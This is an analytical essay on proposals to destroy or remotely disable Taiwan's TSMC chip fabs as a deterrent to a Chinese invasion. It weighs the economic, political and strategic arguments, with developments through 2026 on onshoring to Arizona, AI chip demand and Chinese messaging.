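McKinney replied that an invasion would wreck much of the world economy by itself, so it made little sense to blame the damage on the threat. McKinney also argued that an irreversible loss was "exactly the point", because a threat that left China some hope of capturing working fabs would deter it less.

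He is right that only the additional harm counts. Flournoy's $2 trillion is roughly what the world would lose if TSMC stopped production, which a war could cause even if nobody blew up the fabs. Collins and Erickson's estimate likewise covers a disruption from any cause, including an embargo. But McKinney also infers that Flournoy would want to keep buying chips from occupied Taiwan, which she did not say. Someone might object to destroying the fabs in the hope that Taiwan would win the war or get them back in a settlement.

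This is a particular problem for the automatic device in "Broken Nest", which would go off before anyone knew whether the invasion would succeed. If Taiwan then repelled the invasion, it would have destroyed its best industry for nothing. Cliff, citing his own 2015 analysis, doubted that China could conquer the island, and the more likely he is to be right, the weaker the case for the device.

The size of the damage also affects whether Beijing would believe the threat. *Deterrence Gap* notes that American worries about the foundries going offline might lead Chinese leaders to expect that everyone would want to keep them running, much as Russia kept exporting oil and gas after it invaded Ukraine. In that sense, the threat becomes a bit less credible each time an American official repeats Flournoy's objection.

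### Would captured fabs work?

Sacks thought his most important argument was that the United States could stop the fabs without destroying them, by barring American companies from supporting them. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make tools that deposit very thin layers of material on silicon wafers or find defects a few nanometers across. Without such suppliers, China could not maintain captured equipment, let alone keep up with competitors. Chen Ming-tong had made much the same argument to Taiwanese legislators in 2022.

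Besides American tools, TSMC has to import British and American design software, ASML's EUV machines, and specialty chemicals that come largely from Japan, according to *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023). TSMC's engineers might also refuse to work for a company under Beijing's control, or quietly sabotage the equipment. Production depends on great precision, so even a small loss of effort could devastate it.

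McKinney thought these reassurances were almost invitations to take TSMC. Chinese engineers had surprised many people with what they achieved on older ASML machines, and he expected them to find a good enough solution again, given time. McKinney and Harris noted that about a tenth of Taiwan's expert chip workforce had already moved to China, and they expected China to recruit many of the rest through coercion and bribery. They also doubted that other countries would keep TSMC cut off.

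A large part of the disagreement is therefore about how long China would need. *Deterrence Gap* itself estimates that China might need until the end of the decade or longer to recreate the supply chain for EUV machines. On that estimate, the most advanced captured fabs could stand idle for years under a strict embargo and would be well behind the competition when they restarted. This supports Sacks's argument, but a leader who thinks in decades might accept the wait, and the embargo would have to hold the whole time.

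Collins and Erickson are less sure than Sacks that it would hold. Their 2023 paper imagines a takeover without an invasion, which they consider unlikely but very dangerous. In this scenario, by the summer of 2027, months of Chinese live-fire exercises have frightened off most shipping and cut TSMC's market value from $700 billion to $300 billion. Chinese state-backed investors then offer to buy 51 percent of the company, and Beijing promises to protect Taiwan's sea and air traffic if Taipei accepts. Collins and Erickson think it "very plausible" that American allies, and powerful groups in the United States, would refuse to cut off a Chinese-controlled TSMC because their economies would suffer too much.

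The case weakens Sacks's assumption that Washington could "simply" withhold support. It also would not trigger the "Broken Nest" device, because nothing in it would count as a confirmed invasion. The fabs would change hands with their machines and most of their engineers in place. Collins and Erickson's remedies include a "golden share" that would let Taiwan's government veto a takeover, and employee stock grants that would become void if China gained control.

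### Taiwanese trust and consent

Sacks argued that talk of destroying TSMC helped Chinese propagandists, who were already accusing Washington of planning Taiwan's destruction. He feared that the idea of destroying Taiwan to save it would also make Taiwanese people less willing to resist an invasion. He cited no survey, but if true, this would be a serious problem for McKinney and Harris's proposal, which also includes civil disobedience and guerrilla war. Hioe added that American allies elsewhere would trust Washington less if it attacked a partner's critical infrastructure.

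McKinney blames much of the hostility on Chinese disinformation, which almost always left out that the fabs would be destroyed only in response to an invasion. Hioe's complaint about Taiwanese agency applies to the American threats that O'Brien and Moulton talked about, but not to "Broken Nest", which left the decision to Taiwan.

But leaving the decision to Taiwan makes Chan's political objection harder to answer. In the debate with McKinney and Harris, he said the plan would be a significant political liability for any Taiwanese leader who advocated it, and that the war in Afghanistan should have taught Americans not to propose military solutions disconnected from political realities. Taiwanese officials have since made statements that support his objection. Chen Ming-tong called destruction pointless, and Chiu said the armed forces would not tolerate it. McKinney and Harris acknowledge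 in *Deterrence Gap* that Taiwan had indicated it was unwilling. A threat that Taiwan refuses to make can hardly deter anyone, and an American threat made over Taiwan's objections would do the political damage that Sacks described.

### An example with invented numbers

Simple arithmetic shows which facts the two sides disagree about. Let G be the value to Beijing of working fabs, s the chance that they would still work under occupation, and q the chance that someone carries out the threat to destroy them. If the conquest succeeds, Beijing can expect to gain s × G from the fabs without the threat and (1 − q) × s × G with it. The threat therefore reduces the expected gain by q × s × G.

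Suppose G is 20, s is 0.2 and q is 0.5 (all numbers in this example are invented). The fabs' expected value to Beijing is then 4, and the threat reduces it by 2.

A reduction of 2 is enough only if the decision was already close. If Beijing were sure of winning and preferred invading to waiting by a margin of 1, the threat would make waiting the better choice. If the margin were 30, the threat would cut it to 28 and China would still invade. Doubts about victory shrink the effect, because the threat deprives Beijing of the prize only if it wins the war. At even odds of winning, the threat would cut the margin by 1 instead of 2.

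| Assumption, with G = 20 | s | q | What the threat removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| An embargo keeps captured fabs almost useless | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| China gets the fabs running again | 0.8 | 0.5 | 8 |
| An automatic device is certain to work | 0.2 | 1 | 4 |
| Taiwan will never destroy the fabs | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Sacks and Hioe argue from history that G is small compared with everything else Beijing wants from Taiwan. The dispute over parts, software and engineers is about s. *Deterrence Gap* differs from Sacks on both G and s. The statements from Taipei suggest that q is low.

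Two of the critics' objections also conflict. If captured fabs would never run again, destroying them after a Chinese victory would add little to the world's losses from the invasion. If destroying them would be very expensive, that is largely because they would otherwise keep producing under occupation, so China would have something to lose. A critic can hold both views in part, for instance by worrying about fabs being destroyed in a war that Taiwan goes on to win, but cannot hold both fully.

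The formula leaves out any effect on Taiwanese morale, which could easily be larger than 2. Suppose a successful conquest is worth 100 more to Beijing than a failed one, and resentment of the threat weakens resistance enough to raise China's chance of success from 50 to 53 percent. That adds 3 to the expected value of invading, which is more than the 2 the threat takes away.

Nobody outside Beijing knows how finely balanced the decision to invade is. McKinney and Harris put the probability of an invasion within ten years toward the upper end of a range from 51 to 80 percent, whereas only 10 percent of the specialists in a survey they cite thought that likely. If McKinney and Harris are right, the decision may be close enough for a small deterrent to matter, or Beijing may already favor war too strongly for one to help.

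### Disabling the machines remotely

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable their most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded. The story, which the South China Morning Post ran as *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, cited anonymous sources who said American officials had privately raised the danger with Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts. The sources also said ASML had assured the Dutch government it could shut the machines off remotely. Both companies declined to comment.

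The shut-off applies to EUV machines, which are about the size of a city bus, sell for more than €200 million each and need regular servicing and updates. A fuller version of the story, the Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, says ASML can force the shut-off as part of that upkeep. The technology site TNW (2024) explains that the command could be included in the software updates the machines need during maintenance.

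McKinney welcomed the news as a "cleaner" version of his idea. A software command could reach all the machines at nearly the same time, with less risk of going off by accident than a physical device. He also thought the involvement of ASML and the Dutch government made the threat more credible, presumably because they would not be wrecking their own country's main industry. Using software also avoids some of the political trouble, since nobody would have to bomb anything in Taiwan.

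But McKinney somewhat overstates what Bloomberg found. He writes that the Dutch government had practiced using the switch, while Bloomberg reported only that the government had run simulations of a possible invasion to assess the risks. He also describes Taiwan and ASML as apparently adopting a version of the 2021 proposal and "actively messaging" it. Taiwan's technology minister did imply soon afterward that a shut-off could work over the internet, but "Broken Nest" called for a public declaration, and the Bloomberg story relied on an anonymous leak that both companies refused to discuss. The arrangement Bloomberg described looks more like a plan for keeping the fabs from China, though it may also deter an invasion now that Beijing knows about it.

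A remote shut-off may not add much to an embargo. Bloomberg's sources said EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, which is the argument Sacks and Chen Ming-tong had relied on. A shut-off would stop the machines sooner, and Washington and The Hague would not have to maintain a joint embargo while China used up its stock of parts. It would not affect older fabs that don't use EUV machines. It would also leave the machines intact, so Chinese engineers could try to get them working again. McKinney had argued that a less permanent loss is a weaker deterrent, and by that standard a software lock would deter less than explosives.

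McKinney worried more about whether the command would reach the machines. Fifteen fiber-optic cables connect Taiwan to the internet, and Chinese ships had already cut the two that serve its Matsu islands, supposedly by accident. China could cut the rest before invading, while jamming signals and launching cyberattacks. Taiwan was buying satellite service from OneWeb as a backup, but he considered it inadequate. OneWeb's satellites do not relay data to one another, which makes the network easier to jam than SpaceX's Starlink. Engineers could instead design the machines to shut down whenever they lost contact with ASML, but then an ordinary cable fault might stop much of the world's advanced chip production.

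## Does the chip industry protect Taiwan or endanger it? The debate in 2025 and 2026

Elbridge Colby, who expressed approval of blowing up TSMC when the clip of Moulton reached Twitter, has run policy at the Pentagon since April 2025. His posts went further than anything Moulton said. In May 2023 he wrote that it would be "insane to let TSMC fall into China's hands untouched". He also said that year that the choice was "not just a Taiwanese decision", because the company was too important to everybody else. In 2024 he called disabling or destroying TSMC "table stakes" if China was taking over the island, and said Taiwanese should realize it would be the least of their problems. Data Center Dynamics gathered these posts after President-elect Donald Trump nominated him as undersecretary of defense for policy.

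Colby wrote these comments as a private citizen, working at a think tank he had co-founded. Like O'Brien, he wanted to keep the fabs from China once Taiwan was falling, and his comments gave Taiwan no veto. Hioe (2025) wrote that Colby's suggestion of bombing TSMC had caused alarm and anger in Taiwan. According to Cofacts, Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said he would never agree to the idea and did not think Trump would choose a scorched-earth policy for Taiwan. Lin added that people speak differently in private life than when they represent a government.

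### What Colby has said in office

At his confirmation hearing in March 2025, Colby said Taiwan's fall "would be a disaster for American interests" and pressed Taipei to raise defense spending toward 10 percent of GDP, the Taipei Times reported. In his written answers, he called a rapid Chinese attempt to seize the island the Pentagon's most pressing scenario (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Advance Policy Questions for Elbridge Colby*). Roger Wicker, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, nonetheless thought Colby's view of Taiwan's importance had "softened considerably" (hearing transcript, *To Consider the Nomination of Mr. Elbridge A. Colby*, 2026). The Senate confirmed him the next month with votes from both parties (Chalfant, *Uncommon Bonds*, 2025). He was still in the post in August 2026, when he toured Southeast Asia (Chavez, *Colby pushes back on dwindling stockpile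 reports amid Southeast Asia tour*, 2026).

In office, Colby has talked about stopping an invasion. According to the Taipei Times, he told senators in March 2026 that the armed forces' main focus was a "denial defense" along the first island chain, which includes Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines. The next day he took questions for an hour in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With Elbridge Colby*. He said the Pentagon was not trying to change traditional policy on sensitive issues such as Taiwan, and neither he nor anyone in the audience mentioned TSMC. His silence is weak evidence either way, because he also said the administration meant to be "calibrated and careful about what we say" on China.

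No known US government document adopts the idea. The White House's *2025 National Security Strategy*, in a passage quoted by DefenseScoop, attributes the attention to Taiwan "partly" to semiconductors but "mostly" to location, since the island gives access to the wider Pacific and separates Northeast from Southeast Asia. According to CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?*, the Pentagon's 2026 strategy does not mention Taiwan directly and concentrates on denial along the island chain. Analysts in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. policy unchanged despite Taiwan omission in defense strategy* think the policy has not changed despite the omission.

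If a strategy of denial works, the fabs stay in Taiwanese hands, so the strategy does not need a public plan for them. Colby's posts were about what to do if denial fails, and a government with a plan for that would have good reason to leave it out of a published strategy.

### Moving production to Arizona

Colby said nothing about destroying the fabs, but other members of the administration were trying to move them. Asia Times reports that Taiwan still makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips and 60 percent of all semiconductors. The 60 percent figure probably covers only contract chipmaking, which would explain why it is three times the estimate in *Beyond the Silicon Shield*.

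Trump has repeatedly said that Taiwan "stole" the American chip industry. In September 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Taiwan should move half of its leading chipmaking capacity to the United States. Three days later Vice-Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who led Taiwan's trade negotiators, said her team had never committed to a 50-50 split and would not agree to one. Trump has since said he expects the United States to have half of the chipmaking business by the end of his term in 2029.

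Taiwan agreed in a January 2026 trade deal that its companies would invest $250 billion in American production of semiconductors, energy and artificial intelligence, according to Reuters' *TSMC's Arizona Plants Make Cutting-Edge Chips for Apple, Nvidia* (2026). TSMC had originally committed $65 billion to its American plants and added $100 billion in March 2025. In July 2026 it added another $100 billion, for a total of $265 billion and 12 facilities, according to NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department.

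These are commitments, and most of the money will take years to spend. The four newest fabs will make chips at the 2-nanometer level or better, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*, but BTW Media reports that TSMC has not announced construction or production dates for them. BTW Media also puts the company's worldwide capital spending for 2026 at $60 billion to $64 billion. At that rate, the American total equals more than four years of TSMC's capital spending worldwide.

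In a 2022 paper quoted by Data Center Dynamics, Colby himself doubted that speeding up the move or penalizing TSMC would help Taiwan's defense much in time. He suggested tariffs on a less powerful Taiwanese company instead, such as the petrochemical group Formosa.

### How AI has changed the stakes

Demand for artificial intelligence is one reason the United States cannot wait for the chip plants in Arizona. *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, describes how AI hardware depends on Taiwan. Nvidia's next system for running AI agents, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 supply-chain partners there. AMD's rival system depends on at least five Taiwanese companies, and OpenAI turned to TSMC to make the first chip it helped design. According to the article, the American plants are short of workers and water and are unlikely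 to make a meaningful difference before the competition with China reaches a decisive stage. Fan (2026), in *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*, reported that David Feith, a former National Security Council official, told a forum in Taipei that Taiwan's role was irreplaceable for the foreseeable future.

The dependence has started to affect disputes unrelated to defense. In May 2026, four Republican lawmakers urged the US International Trade Commission to enforce American patent rights in a case involving TSMC. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as part of a fight over whether the company deserves special consideration because the United States needs its chips to stay ahead in AI.

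The effect on China is less clear. AI gives Beijing more reason to want working fabs, because American controls have restricted its access to advanced chips since 2022. But the Council on Foreign Relations article argues that AI has raised Taiwan's importance much more for Washington, because Beijing wanted the island anyway. It notes that Chinese regulators are considering a rule to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC. The article argues that this rule would make little sense if Xi Jinping were after the fabs.

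That inference is somewhat hasty. A government that expected a war to wreck the fabs, or an embargo to idle them, would also want its companies to stop relying on them beforehand. Whatever its motive, the rule would leave China with less to lose.

This makes the threat Moulton described less advantageous for the United States than it was in 2023. Destroying the fabs would cut off Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI from most of their best chips, while Chinese AI companies that had already switched to domestic plants would lose much less. A Chinese leader might even see the damage to American AI as a benefit of invading.

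### Would Washington fight for the chips?

Addison predicted in 2000 that American companies' need for Taiwanese hardware would bring the United States into a war. Lin Chia-lung made a version of this case for the AI era in *Foreign Affairs* on November 3, 2026, though he wrote about partnership rather than war. He cited Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's description of AI as a five-layer cake, with energy and chips at the bottom and applications at the top. Lin argued that the United States needs an advantage in every layer to beat China, and that it needs Taiwan to get one. He also rejected the charge of theft, saying Taiwanese manufacturing had lowered American companies' costs and let them concentrate on design and research.

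In Voice of America's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026), a State Department spokesperson replied by calling Taiwan a global leader in several fields and welcoming the jobs and technology that TSMC's latest $100 billion investment would bring. The quoted statement contains no promise about Taiwan's defense. Despite its importance, Taiwan is also not a full member of Pax Silica, the American initiative on secure chip supply chains, which has 25 signatories and lists Taiwan as a "Non-Signatory Participant".

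Lyle Goldstein, an American specialist on China, worries that Lin's approach might succeed. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (2026), he writes that TSMC's investment could give the United States a sizable economic interest in protecting Taiwan, and may come to look like "a large bribe". He does not think protecting the fabs can justify a war with a nuclear power that cares far more about the island. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favors a more restrained foreign policy, had taken the same position in *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024).

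So Lin and Goldstein largely agree that chips give Washington a stake in Taiwan, but disagree over whether Washington should act on that stake. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025) disputes the premise, calling the silicon shield a myth that works against Taiwan. It argues that the United States has wanted to keep the island out of Communist hands since 1945, while Taiwan has been a chip power for two decades at most. The word "mostly" in the National Security Strategy supports this view. But a secondary motive can still matter when a president decides whether to risk a war, and Trump talks about Taiwan's chips far more in terms of business than strategy.

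### Onshoring and Taiwan's protection

Moulton worried in 2023 that moving chip production to the United States would lead Beijing to think the Americans no longer needed Taiwan. Opposition politicians in Taipei raised the same concern after TSMC's March 2025 announcement. Taiwan News reported that Fu Kun-chi, who leads the KMT's legislators, told Premier Cho Jung-tai that sending advanced production abroad could undermine the silicon shield. Modern Diplomacy's *The 'Silicon Drain'* (2025) later made a similar complaint about American negotiators, who by then wanted Taiwanese companies to train American workers and hand over know-how as well as build factories.

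The government gave two answers that do not fit together very well. Cho said it could not dictate how private companies operate, though the economics ministry would review major investments. The economics minister, J. W. Kuo, was firmer, telling legislators that his ministry must approve TSMC's investments and would not allow any that threatened national security or economic development (Zafar, *TSMC's $100 Billion Made In America Plan Will Need Economic Ministry's Approval*). The government therefore had a veto, but using it against a project that Trump had announced at the White House would have been risky while Washington was threatening tariffs.

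Some American writers think Taiwan would be safer with less of the industry. The National Interest's *The 'Silicon Shield' Is a Danger to Taiwan and America* argues that the shield encourages Taipei to treat its vulnerability as a source of safety and neglect its own defense, in the belief that its foreign customers will protect it. It recommends that the United States supply weapons while eroding Taiwan's dominance in chips. Feith considers that dominance secure for now, but he told the Taipei forum that it would be concerning if Taiwan underinvested in asymmetric defense, meaning cheap weapons such as mines and mobile missiles that help a small force hold off a large one.

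Moulton fears that TSMC's Arizona plants would weaken the American interest in Taiwan, but Goldstein thinks they may strengthen it. Timing could explain part of the difference. While the plants still depend on TSMC's research and engineers in Taiwan, a war would damage an investment on American soil as well as the supply of chips. Once the plants could run and improve without Taiwan, Washington would have less to lose, and Moulton's fear would become more realistic.

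Flournoy objected to the threat to destroy TSMC mainly because of the damage to the world economy, and that damage would shrink as other countries learned to make the same chips. Beijing would then find an American threat easier to believe, but losing the fabs would also hurt China less if it could buy the chips elsewhere. Taiwanese critics would have better grounds for suspecting that Washington considered the island disposable.

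### Pham and Scholten on chokepoints

Many Taiwanese still believe that the world's reliance on their chips helps protect them, according to Asia Times. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, has called the industry a silicon shield but has also said that a war would destroy TSMC along with everything else. Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that the industry does help deter China, but that most people misunderstand how.

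Pham and Scholten draw on their own study, which found that trade still discourages military conflict, though what countries trade matters more than how much. The goods that matter are those a country can neither get elsewhere nor capture. They write that a country exporting $10 billion of ordinary steel is much more vulnerable than one exporting $1 billion of irreplaceable optics for chipmaking machines.

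In most of their historical examples, ordinary trade failed to prevent war. Japan seized Indonesia's oil fields in the Second World War because an army can capture oil. Russia invaded Ukraine despite trading heavily with Europe, then redirected its energy exports with manageable disruption. Both cases fit an older theory that Pham and Scholten cite. The political scientist Dale Copeland argued that dependence on trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect the trade to continue, and that it may encourage war if they expect to lose it.

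Pham and Scholten argue that chips differ because no country can make advanced ones alone. If TSMC needed only Taiwanese inputs, China would have a strong incentive to invade, since it could seize the fabs and take the lead in the industry. But TSMC depends on foreign suppliers, which China would not capture by taking Taiwan. They therefore prefer the term "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together.

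Pham and Scholten's argument gives Sacks's point about captured fabs a broader theoretical basis. But their examples show why conquest would be unprofitable, and are much less relevant to a government that wants territory for other reasons. They acknowledge that chokepoints share some of the weaknesses of economic integration as a deterrent.

Copeland's theory also poses a problem for them, similar to the one McKinney and Harris saw in American export controls. The less China can buy now, the less future trade it would lose by going to war. Beijing could also retaliate against an embargo, since Pham and Scholten say that some of the raw materials come from China and that losing any link would break the chain.

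### A Chinese promise to TSMC

Chinese messaging in 2022 and 2023 focused on the claim that the Americans would destroy TSMC. In August 2026, Hupan Kanju (roughly "watching the situation from the lakeside"), a Chinese social media account that covers Taiwan affairs, described how TSMC might fare if Beijing took over.

yam News, a Taiwanese portal, carried a summary on August 28, which calls the account a Beijing one. Hupan Kanju proposed three assurances. Political change would not harm TSMC's control over its own business or its ability to develop technology. The company would gain closer access to the mainland's enormous market, and smaller businesses and ordinary Taiwanese would share in the growth. The account said real security for TSMC would come from integrating the two sides' industries until each was irreplaceable to the other, which is close to the silicon shield argument with the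 United States left out.

The Taiwanese summary presents all this as a reply to American talk of destroying TSMC. It opens by saying that "the American side" has declared since 2021 that it would destroy the company if China attacked, then recounts "Broken Nest" and the statements of O'Brien and Colby. But "Broken Nest" was a proposal by two scholars for Taiwan to destroy TSMC, not an American position. The passages attributed to the account itself are mostly about governing Taiwan after unification, so the Taiwanese outlet may have added some of the contrast.

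The article shows that at least one Chinese commentator thinks Taiwanese worries about property, careers and living standards deserve an answer, and that the future on offer includes a working TSMC. This is a noticeable change from Chen Wenling's talk of seizing the company. The article does not show what Beijing plans to do with the fabs. The summary identifies no government office behind the account. Even an official promise would be a poor guide to what would happen in a war, when the army's needs and foreign suppliers' reactions would matter more. Taiwanese readers have also seen what happened to an earlier promise of autonomy in Hong Kong.

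Beijing could let TSMC's managers run the company and give it all the Chinese customers it wanted, but Beijing could not supply ASML's spare parts or the American tools and software. The assurances in the summary do not cover where TSMC would get them.
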